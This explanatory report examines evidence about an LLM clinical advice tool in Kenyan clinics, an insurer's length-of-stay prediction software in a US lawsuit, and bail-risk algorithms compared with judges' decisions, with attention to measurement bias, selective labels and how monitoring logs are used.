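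The physicians often disagreed with each other. On treatment errors, their kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.22. Two physicians therefore agreed about 61% of the time on whether a visit contained a treatment error, compared with about 50% if they had guessed. Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference rather than create a false one, so it does not explain the result, but a bias shared by all the raters could.

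Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients answered. Visits with AI Consult took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seventeen of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. The raters didn't know which group they were scoring, which protects against favouritism in the scores, but the companies still chose what to measure and how to present it.

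### A trial that measured treatment failure

A later trial provides better evidence on patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but did not help design or analyse the trial. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

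The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis. The physicians who judged these cases did not know which group each patient was in. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures", which is misleading without the raw counts of failures, since these were slightly higher with AI Consult. Adjustment can reverse the direction because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients with AI Consult and 9% of those without. Agweyu and colleagues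 conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one remains possible.

The trial may understate the effect of the warnings. It began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably just spent ten weeks with AI Consult, and anything they had learned from it would reduce the difference between the groups. The trial also added no incentives to follow the advice, whereas Penda had pressed clinicians to follow it in the earlier study.

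Six Kenyan family physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as better decision-making, but counts of particular decisions show no such improvement.

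| Decision | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct antibiotic treatment, including none, for patients with a fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in children under five whom staff assessed for it | 49 of 130 (38%) | 43 of 120 (36%) |
| Malaria drugs prescribed without a positive test | 6 of 30 (20%) | 7 of 29 (24%) |

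All of these differences could be due to chance. Some of the groups are small, so a real improvement is still possible.

### From fewer rated errors to better health

Both studies judged care from the written record, where a clinician who listens to a child's chest but does not write it down looks the same as one who never listened. By the end of the 2025 study, the median note was about 600 characters with AI Consult and 490 without it. In the trial, clinicians could also copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the physicians may partly have been rating the model's text. This problem most affects history-taking, where the 2025 study found its largest reduction in errors, 32%. Deleting an unnecessary prescription, however, changes the care itself. In the trial, spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower with AI Consult after adjustment, while the model cost 4 cents.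 The researchers chose that analysis after the trial, so the result needs confirming.

Raters and the model may also judge care by similar standards. Penda's instructions to the model include summaries of clinical guidelines, and physicians rate treatment partly by whether it follows guidelines. If a guideline does not suit a patient, both the model and the raters may count a sensible departure from it as an error. One clinician in the 2025 survey complained that "the AI rates me red" for prescribing injections, even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything.

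Two results fit this concern. Visits with AI Consult had 19% to 22% fewer treatment errors when OpenAI's own models rated them, but 13% fewer when the physicians did. Korom and colleagues suggest that this difference could be an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. In the trial, the six physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings together with the clinicians' responses. They approved 180 of the 195 decisions to follow the advice fully, but only 18 of the 232 decisions not to follow it. The clinicians may usually have been wrong to reject the advice, but the physicians had just read it and may also have used it as their standard.

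Even a real error often does no visible harm, because many infections clear up whatever the clinician prescribes. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI Consult, yet about 96% of the patients who answered said they felt better eight days later.

This limits how much a trial could find. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and AI Consult prevented 13% of errors of every kind, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. The trial was sized to detect a fall to 1%, so it could easily have missed an effect this small. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. A trial of any size would miss some benefits, because unneeded antibiotics do harm mainly by breeding resistant bacteria, which a 14-day follow-up does not measure.

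In the 2025 study, patients whom physicians considered wrongly medicated sought care elsewhere less often (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medicines (12.3%). A clinic that judged its staff by whether patients went elsewhere would therefore reward unnecessary prescriptions.

### Errors without a warning, and warnings that are wrong

Korom and colleagues compared the last colour that the model gave in each visit with the physicians' ratings.

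| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colours help predict errors in diagnosis and treatment, but a third of visits with a green result for treatment still contained an error by the physicians' standard. The error rate for the choice of tests was about 30% whatever the colour. A green result is a language model's own judgment, so it has the same weaknesses as a model's stated confidence, and it may reassure a clinician who would otherwise have reconsidered.

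Staff safety reports describe three cases in the group with AI Consult in which the model did not suggest a safer course. One patient received a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and in another case the clinician overlooked a positive test for a stomach infection. In other cases, the clinician had not entered the facts the model needed to check the decision.

The advice can be harmful too. In the trial, the physicians judged 42 of the 1,000 red warnings at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Two reviews of the 2024 version had very different results. Penda's quality team found no harmful advice in 99 responses. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, co-written by Penda staff, reports that a panel of trained physicians found harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 records (7.8%), and that it remained in the final notes in 67 cases. At a rate of 7.8%, the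 chance of finding none in 99 responses would be less than one in a thousand, so either the advice changed between the two reviews or the two teams applied different standards.

### What the log shows about clinicians

Penda's main measure of how clinicians respond is the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response on any part of the record was red. At first it was 35% to 40% both with and without AI Consult, so the warnings were making little difference. Penda then sped up the software, coached clinicians, and told each one their rate and how it compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% without it.

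A high rate may mean that clinicians did not see the warnings, dismissed them unread, or read them and disagreed. Some clinicians also typed up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the warning came too late to be useful. The log does not distinguish between these cases, although each calls for a different response from a manager.

In the log, the share of visits whose first response was red, before the clinician could correct anything, fell from 45% to 35% in the group with AI Consult. It stayed between 45% and 50% in the comparison group. If Penda had made the model more lenient, the share would have fallen in both groups, because the model also ran in shadow mode for the comparison group.

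Korom and colleagues interpret the fall as learning. They considered whether a warning about the history might have prompted a better prescription later in the same visit, which would be correction rather than learning. But first warnings also became rarer for history-taking, which comes before most other advice. It is unclear from the log whether clinicians asked better questions or just learned which phrases avoid a warning. Penda could test this by returning some experienced users to shadow mode and having an observer compare what they do with what they write. The test would also show whether clinicians had come to depend on the warnings, which matters because Agweyu and colleagues caution that sustained reliance could erode their skills.

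Silent monitoring can record signs of an emergency without alerting the clinician. A young adult in the comparison group died after a visit for chest pain with a fast heartbeat. The model had logged several red warnings that the heart and lungs needed closer examination, but the clinician could not see them. A clinic that runs a silent check should decide beforehand whether anyone will watch for emergencies.

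### Learning or discipline

Penda used the log to teach. Managers praised clinicians who used the tool well, and respected colleagues coached the others. Robert Korom of Penda told TIME that the company had many ideas for training guides based on the AI's feedback. Teaching from the log has an advantage over an occasional audit because it can reveal that a clinician repeatedly prescribes antibiotics for colds while the clinician still remembers the patients. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% in the coaching period and 4% in the month before it. Practice and faster software may account for some of the larger reduction.

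The argument for discipline starts with clinicians who do not respond to coaching. By the end of the 2025 study, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates of visits left in red had almost none, but those with the highest rates had begun to leave more again. If a clinician keeps dismissing correct warnings about dangerous drugs, patients have a strong claim to protection, and an employer who has the record but does not act shares the responsibility.

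But the log is weak evidence against an individual clinician. The physicians who rated the visits found no diagnostic error in 54% of those that ended in red for diagnosis. A clinician whose true rate is 20% and who sees 35 patients in a week could easily score anywhere from 7% to 33% by chance. Clinicians with sicker patients may also trigger more warnings. During the first month of the 2025 study, an infant with low oxygen died after several red warnings to give oxygen. A manager reading that log might blame the clinician, but the pop-ups were unreliable at the time and nobody was tracking whether clinicians acknowledged them.

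Punishment would also change what clinicians write. They could record an examination they had not done, or leave the medication field blank until the patient had gone, much as some employees in the record-keeping survey altered data before an audit. Managers would then see fewer red results while care stayed the same or got worse.

Clinicians have reasons to object to the monitoring itself. Bogdanffy (2026) reviewed primary care clinicians' views of AI and reported concerns about privacy, legal liability and bias. Clinicians who know that managers can see every ignored warning may follow bad advice to protect themselves. The database also keeps first drafts that a clinician corrected a minute later.

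One reply is that Penda already audited notes and held peer reviews before AI Consult, and that checking every visit may be fairer than checking only those that led to a complaint. Another is that clinicians seem to like the tool. All 36 clinicians with AI Consult who answered Penda's anonymous survey said it improved their care, but 21 others did not answer, and liking the tool's warnings is not the same as agreeing to a personal score. The published results cover quality and satisfaction, not how managers should use the log.

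The log is better suited to choosing visits for review than to deciding who was at fault. A physician could read the selected records without seeing the colours, check that the warning had appeared on the screen, and ask the clinician for an explanation. This review would be much easier if clinicians had a short field to record their reason whenever they kept a decision marked red. Recorded reasons would also protect clinicians as expectations change. Korom told TIME that the results had "shifted what we expect as standard of care within Penda", and once a tool becomes the standard, employers may hold clinicians to its output even if it is designed to leave every decision to the clinician.

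## Predicted length of stay and coverage denials at a US insurer

Managers at a US insurer allegedly set a target for how closely patients' stays should match the predictions of nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. A lawsuit filed in November 2023 accuses the insurer, UnitedHealth Group, of using the software in place of doctors to end coverage. The company denies this, and no court has yet decided who is right.

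Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Some members get it through Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under contract with the government. Since July 2019, a company called naviHealth has reviewed whether UnitedHealthcare's plans should pay for care after a hospital stay. A UnitedHealth subsidiary bought naviHealth in May 2020. NaviHealth has been called Home & Community Care since 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

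### From a predicted stay to a denial

Suppose an 82-year-old woman breaks her hip and moves from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. nH Predict compares her with similar past patients and estimates how many days she will stay. It also estimates how much function she will regain, how much therapy she will have and what help she will need at home. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed with sworn statements from senior naviHealth staff, describes how the company decides on coverage:

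1. Before she enters the facility, a reviewer considers whether the plan will cover the stay. This is called prior authorisation.
2. Once she is there, a care coordinator, such as a nurse or therapist, sets a date for reviewing her case. nH Predict helps to set the date, but the coordinator has the final say.
3. The coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician.
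4. The medical director decides whether she still meets Medicare's criteria. She must need skilled care every day and, as a practical matter, be able to get it only as an inpatient.
5. If the medical director ends coverage, she receives a notice and can appeal.

Reviewers and coordinators may approve care but not deny it. The company says that only medical directors deny coverage, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict.

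Even on this account, the estimate could affect the result. If it is too short, the first review may come too early and more reviews may follow. Suppose a doctor wrongly ends coverage in 5% of reviews. If the errors are independent, having three reviews instead of one raises a patient's chance of wrongly losing coverage from 5% to about 14% (1 − 0.95³).

The estimate may also have reached the doctors. From 2019 until May 2023, reviewers ran an nH Predict report when they referred a prior authorisation request to a medical director. UnitedHealth Group states that medical directors never relied on these reports to deny care. To test that claim, an auditor would need to know whether each doctor opened the report before deciding. The auditor could also compare denial rates before and after May 2023. A fall would suggest the reports had contributed to denials, unless something else changed at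 the same time.

### The alleged target for staff

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that he had one of its plans, that someone appealed on his behalf, and that it did not cover his care after the denial, but it denies that it did anything wrong.

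HEALTH CARE un-covered also reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients.

UnitedHealth Group argues in its memorandum that coordinators' performance measures are irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care. The memorandum does not address whether the 1% target existed. The company agreed to produce documents showing that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied.

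| Claim | Where it comes from | Company's position | Court finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict replaced doctors in denying coverage | The plaintiffs' complaint | Denies it, with sworn statements | None |
| Staff had to keep stays within 1% of the prediction | A newsletter citing internal documents | Argues that coordinators' measures are irrelevant | None on whether the target existed |
| Denials of care after hospital more than doubled after naviHealth and nH Predict arrived in 2019 | A 2024 US Senate staff report | Objects that the Senate inquiry also covered other tools | None on the cause |

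The court cited the Senate figure when it ruled on which records the company must produce. The figure does not distinguish the software's effect from that of naviHealth's staff, who began reviewing these cases at the same time.

### When agreement stops being evidence

An insurer has legitimate reasons to compare actual stays with predicted ones. A coordinator whose patients stay much longer than similar patients elsewhere may be slow to arrange care at home, and one whose patients nearly all leave on the predicted day may be following the estimate without reading the records. But once managers punish staff for departing from the prediction, careful staff also have a reason to follow it.

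Suppose nH Predict estimates a 20-day stay for each of 100 patients, but 40 of them need 20 days and 60 need 26. The average stay needed is then 23.6 days.

| | Staff judge freely | Staff must average within 1% of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Average days needed | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| Average days covered | 23.6 | 20.2 |
| Apparent error in the prediction | 18% | 1% |
| Needed days without coverage, all patients | 0 | 340 |

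The model is equally wrong in both columns, but in the second it would appear almost perfect in an audit that compared predicted days with covered days. Retraining the model on those stays would lead it to estimate that such patients need about 20 days. As in the radiotherapy example, the prediction helps cause the outcome that seems to confirm it. Staff agreement is no better as evidence that the model is accurate, and the same caution applies when probation officers agree with a risk score.

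Coordinators choose which cases the doctors see, so the company's argument that coordinators cannot deny care only partly addresses this concern. If a target led coordinators to refer twice as many patients, and doctors still ended coverage for half of those referred, denials would double. The company could reply that doctors who apply Medicare's criteria correctly would approve the extra patients who still need care. The effect of a target therefore depends partly on how often the doctors are wrong.

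An auditor could compare the dates when stays ended with the predicted dates to look for signs that staff were under pressure to follow the software. If 10% of stays ended on the predicted day before the insurer introduced a target and 40% did afterwards, while patients were no healthier, staff were probably fitting their decisions to the prediction. A better safeguard is for coordinators to record their own estimate before they see the software's. The insurer should also track what happens after coverage ends, including whether patients return to hospital and whether families pay for more care themselves.

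### Appeals as a biased sample

Appeals are the most visible evidence about wrong denials. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, the plaintiffs claim the company knows its algorithm has "a 90% error rate". HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that this figure is the share of appealed denials that patients got reversed, and that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

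If patients appeal one denial in 500, 100,000 denials produce 200 appeals. If 90% of those appeals succeed, 180 denials are reversed, or 0.18% of the total. Nobody has reviewed the 99,800 denials that weren't appealed, so even if every appeal was decided correctly, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials out of 100,000 | Overall error rate |
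|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 | 0.18% |
| 5% | 5,170 | 5.2% |
| 50% | 50,080 | 50.1% |
| 100% | 99,980 | 99.98% |

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, in which case 90% is too high for denials in general. But some of the sickest patients may have strong cases and be too ill to appeal, or have no relative to do it for them, so neither the size nor the direction of the bias is known. A reversal can also reflect new medical records that the first doctor did not have. An appeal tests the decision to end coverage, so a reversal doesn't show that the predicted number of days was wrong.

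The 0.2% appeal rate may not be reliable. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorisation requests in 2023, and that patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. These figures cover many kinds of care and every insurer, but the appeal rate is 60 times higher. If patients appeal 12% of denials and win 80% of the appeals, 9.6% of denials are reversed, and the true error rate could be anywhere from 9.6% to 97.6%, depending on how many unappealed denials were wrong. It also cites federal investigators who found that, for skilled nursing stays, plans reversed 97% of the appealed denials that naviHealth had processed. That rate also doesn't show how many unappealed denials were wrong.

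A random sample of unappealed denials would narrow the range considerably. Suppose independent physicians review 400 of them against Medicare's criteria, using the records available on the day of the denial, and judge 80 wrong. The estimated error rate would be 20%, plus or minus about four percentage points. The margin would be nearly the same whether the sample came from 10,000 denials or a million. The physicians should not see the prediction or the original decision, and the sample should include some approved stays so that they can't assume every case was a denial. Two physicians should read each case, since the Nairobi raters often disagreed about what counted as an error.

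Such a sample would still miss patients who never received a denial. If a coordinator plans a discharge around the predicted date and the family accepts it, the patient may leave too early with no denial to appeal. Auditors would need to sample those stays separately.

UnitedHealth Group told the court that it had offered the plaintiffs the records of a random sample of class members (the patients on whose behalf they are suing) and that the plaintiffs never replied. The court instead ordered the company to identify the staff involved in denial notices for 300 class members. That will help the plaintiffs find witnesses, but it will not produce an error rate unless the 300 are chosen at random and physicians review their cases.

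### Which claims survived, and which records the court ordered

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He allowed two to proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied duty to carry out a contract in good faith. Both rely on documents in which UnitedHealthcare told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so neither depends on statutory rules about human review. In June 2025, the judge limited the claims to breaches of those documents.

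The company then asked the court to start with evidence on whether nH Predict had replaced physicians and leave broader questions for later. The court refused that September because splitting the process would cause delay and duplicate work, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled on individual categories of records in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*.

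| Subject | The company must produce | The company may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of skilled nursing care | Policies and training since 2017; documents discussing nH Predict | Records on types of facility where naviHealth does not use nH Predict |
| Design of nH Predict | Its goals and expected benefits; the names of its developers | Data, rules, source code and the medical guidelines behind it |
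| Purchase of naviHealth | Records on care after hospital and projected savings | Company-wide value, revenue and profit |
| Investigations | Government inquiries into AI in these coverage decisions | Internal investigations |
| Staff | Performance measures and discipline for coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of other naviHealth staff |
| Oversight | The AI Review Board's work on nH Predict; its members' names | |

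The staff records matter most for the alleged target, because they could show whether it existed, whether it applied to medical directors as well as coordinators, and whether managers disciplined anyone for missing it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota chose the earlier starting date so that the plaintiffs could compare incentives, discipline and denials before and after nH Predict was introduced. The plaintiffs cannot rebuild the model without its source code or data, but they could still check its predictions against patients' needs if they obtained the predictions and information about those needs.

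The court first gave the company 21 days, then extended the deadline to 29 April. The company's lawyers blamed the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting nearly nine years of records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) allowed more time in May.

The two sides have since disputed damages. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, 2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their plans because they did not get the review the company had promised. The company wants to rely on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that it had raised the defence too late, but on 1 September 2026 the judge allowed the company to amend its answer.

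The judge has not yet decided whether the case can proceed as a class action. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request this, and under it the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may slip, because in its later *Scheduling Order* (2026) the court extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October and asked both sides to propose other changes.

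The main factual question, whether nH Predict made coverage decisions, also remains open. A trial could answer it without showing how accurate the predictions were. If doctors made every decision, the company could defeat the claim that software replaced them, even if nH Predict routinely underestimated how long patients needed care. The company could be in breach of contract if software made the decisions, even if the predictions were accurate.

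## Comparing judges' bail decisions with predicted risk

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant outright, set an amount of money that the defendant must post before release, or order detention. The choice rests largely on what the defendant would do if released, so researchers have checked judges' decisions afterwards by using software to predict that behaviour from past cases and comparing the predictions with the judges' choices.

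### Whom New York's judges released

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 defendants whom police arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and who came before a judge for a release decision. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. State law told judges to consider only that risk, so the researchers chose a missed court date as the outcome. (The paper calls this outcome "crime" for convenience, which makes its headline claim of a 24.8% cut in crime easy to misread.)

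The audit had three steps:

1. The researchers trained a model on past defendants whom judges had released. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and uses the current charge, the criminal record and age, but not race.
2. They applied it to 110,938 other defendants, including those in jail.
3. They sorted these defendants by predicted risk and checked what share judges had released at each level.

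The model's AUC was 0.707, so it ranked defendants only moderately well. Judges released over 90% of the defendants with the lowest predicted risk, but they also released 48.5% of the riskiest 1%, whose predicted risk averaged 62.6%. Of those released from this riskiest group, 56.3% missed a court date, so they really were high-risk. If judges had ranked defendants as the model did, they would have released nearly everyone below some level of risk and nearly no one above it.

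Judges who release defendants with high predicted risk may have failed to see the risk, or they may have seen it and thought jail too harsh. The releases alone don't prove that the judges made mistakes. To tell which explanation is right, an auditor has to know how the judges ranked defendants by risk, and courts don't record that.

### Outcomes that detention hides

The audit also has no outcomes for detained defendants, because they cannot miss court. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, 12 of whom miss a court date, and detains the other 20. The true risk in the whole group could be anywhere from 12%, if all 20 would have come to court, to 32%, if none would have.

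Selective labels affect a model's training as well as its evaluation. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) compares five ways of handling the missing outcomes, using 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. The last column of the table shows each one applied to the 100 defendants above.

| What the developer does with detained defendants | What this assumes | Estimated risk for all 100 |
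|---|---|---|
| Keeps the recorded outcome, "appeared" | All would have come if released | 12% |
| Records all of them as having missed court | None would have come | 32% |
| Leaves them out | They resemble the released defendants | 15% |
| Leaves them out, but gives more weight to released defendants of a kind that judges usually detained | The data contain every fact that influenced the judge | Depends on the records |
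| Copies the outcomes of the most similar released defendants | People with similar records behave alike | Depends on the records |

Steging and Zbiegień trained three types of model with each method. The choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice of model did, although the two methods that leave out detained defendants gave almost the same results. Testing can't show which method is right, because detained defendants' outcomes are missing from the test cases too. The models were also weak, with a correlation of only about 0.1 between prediction and outcome for released defendants, so the choice of method might have a larger or smaller effect on a better model.

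The first two methods give implausible predictions but useful lower and upper limits. A court that buys a risk score should ask which method the developer used, because the choice also affects what a defendant can challenge. Steging and Zbiegień point out that a defendant cannot disprove a filled-in outcome, since nobody can show what he would have done if released.

Developers must also decide which defendants' outcomes to treat as missing. Of the Pennsylvania defendants who did not pay their bail in full, 99.3% came to court, mostly because they were in jail. The researchers treated these outcomes as unknown even though a judge had formally granted bail.

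### A lenient judge and a strict one

Kleinberg and colleagues avoid much of the problem by comparing judges who release different shares of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 similar cases, and the lenient judge releases 90 people while the strict judge releases 80. The auditor treats the 10 people with the highest predicted risk among the lenient judge's 90 as if they had been detained. The lenient judge released all of the remaining 80, so the auditor knows what each of them did and can compare their outcomes with those of the strict judge's 80.

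| | Detained | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| Lenient judge, then 10 more at random | 20 | 80 | 16 |
| Strict judge | 20 | 80 | 15 |
| Lenient judge, then the 10 riskiest | 20 | 80 | 12 |

In this invented example, the strict judge's extra detentions prevent three missed court dates. Random choice would prevent two, and the model's choices would prevent six. The comparison also helps show whether judges knowingly accept high risks. A strict judge who ranked defendants well would start by detaining the riskiest people the lenient judge had released.

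New York's stricter judges did not detain the riskiest defendants first. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 76.3%. The second group could have drawn all its extra detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from there. The rest came from throughout the range of predicted risk. These extra detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9%, whereas choosing the same number of people by predicted risk would have reduced them by 20.1%. Averaged over all four stricter groups, choosing by predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction as the judges with only 48% as many extra detentions.

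The method assumes that lenient and strict judges hear similar cases. In New York, the judge on duty hears whichever cases come in, rather than being assigned cases by lottery. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compared judges only within the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week. Within these groups, the defendants' recorded characteristics did not differ systematically between lenient and strict judges. Unrecorded characteristics could still differ, though it is hard to see why they would if the recorded ones do not.

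The comparison also assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at using facts missing from the data. Suppose the lenient judge noticed that ten people were planning to flee and detained only them. Part of the success in the last row of the table would then come from the judge, and the model could not repeat it alone. To check for this, the researchers trained a model only on people whom the most lenient judges had released, then used it to predict outcomes for people whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had screened people unusually well, the predicted risks would have been too low. The predictions closely matched the actual outcomes, so the lenient judges probably did not screen people better.

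### What a different ranking might achieve

Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a larger change, in which every release decision follows the model's ranking. This would jail some people whom judges had released and release some whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to estimate outcomes for the second group, using the rate among released defendants with similar records.

| Per 1,000 defendants | In jail | Missed court |
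|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 264 | 113 |
| Model, with the same number in jail | 264 | about 85 |
| Model, with the same number of missed court dates | about 154 | 113 |

The model could therefore reduce missed court dates by about 25%, or the number of people in jail by about 42%. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, gives almost the same figures for the version of the study published in 2018. A replication with 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large US counties found smaller reductions, of 19% in missed court dates and new arrests combined, or 25% in the number of people in jail.

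These figures come from policy simulations that assume judges would follow the model's ranking in every case, which no court has tested. Kleinberg and colleagues say that the figures show the possible scale of the gains and are not a proposal to let software decide. The gains also depend on the outcomes filled in for people whom judges detained. The most pessimistic version assumes that everyone whom the most lenient judges detained would have missed court if released. In that version, the reduction in missed court dates is about 14%, and the reduction in jail numbers is about 19%. Some gain remains because most of it comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges released, and their outcomes are known.

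### Facts that only the judge sees

A judge sees the defendant, hears both lawyers and may learn things that are not recorded in the data. Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, show how this could reverse a model's risk ranking. Suppose 40% of young men would miss court, compared with 5% of young women and 10% of older people. Judges know each defendant's sex, so they detain the young men and release everyone else, but the data include only age. Among released defendants, 5% of the young and 10% of the old miss court, so a model trained on these data would rate young people as safer. But if half the young defendants are men, the true average risk for young people is 22.5%, more than twice that for older people.

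Jung and colleagues studied 165,055 cases of nonviolent offences in a large city to see how much this might matter in practice. They allowed for an unrecorded fact that affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour, and calculated a range of results for each possible release policy. The ranges were widest for policies furthest from what judges already did, where the data provide the least direct evidence. Even so, some policies would have released more people than the judges did and led to fewer missed court dates. The ranges depend on the form the researchers assumed for the unrecorded fact, but they contained the true answer in tests on synthetic data.

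*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasons that magistrates in Harris County, Texas, gave on court forms for decisions the paper's models could not predict. One defendant had missed court but told the magistrate he had been in custody elsewhere at the time. The magistrate released him on a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance. Two family assault cases looked alike in the data, but the violence was much worse in one, and only the defendant in the less violent case got a personal bond. An auditor with only the database would see a risky release in the first example and inconsistent decisions in the second, but both have a reasonable explanation.

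Facts like these could improve decisions in particular cases, but decisions could still be worse on average if judges also respond to things that don't predict behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone, without data on who had missed court. If judges used the unrecorded facts well, they should have done better than this model, but they did worse. The second-most-lenient group of judges reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. Detaining the same number of people, starting with those the model predicted judges were most likely to detain, would have reduced them by 13.4%.

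The imitation most likely outperformed the judges' actual decisions because judges are inconsistent, and the same judge treats similar defendants differently for reasons unrelated to risk. Pooling the views of many judges may also have helped, since the average of several guesses is often better than a single guess. But pooling doesn't fully explain the result, because models trained on only one judge's cases also outperformed the actual decisions.

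### Judges who override a recommendation

New York's judges already had a simple six-item checklist, but Kleinberg and colleagues did not study when judges departed from it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city, where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. It compared each judge's results with the algorithm's at the same release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look less accurate.

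The algorithm would have released some people whom judges detained, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. Suppose the algorithm would release the 80 defendants with the lowest scores out of every 100. Some judges release 80% of this low-score group, and 10% of those released miss court or face a new arrest. Other judges release 90% of the group, and the rate is 11%. If the rate keeps rising at this pace, it would be about 12% for a judge who releases all 80, or between nine and ten people. A judge who releases a different 80 out of the 100 does better than the algorithm only if fewer of them miss court or face a new arrest. The estimate assumes that the trend continues, but the results were similar when the researchers extrapolated in other ways.

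At the judges' own release rates, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. After allowing for chance, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience to the others, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants with similar records, so the difference seems to lie in how they used other information:

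- The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an address in another state, which predicts little, and too little weight to aggravating factors, which predict more.
- They were more likely to set money bail, while the better judges more often ordered treatment for drug use or counselling for mental health problems.
- They detained more low-risk defendants after a different defendant from one of their hearings had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.
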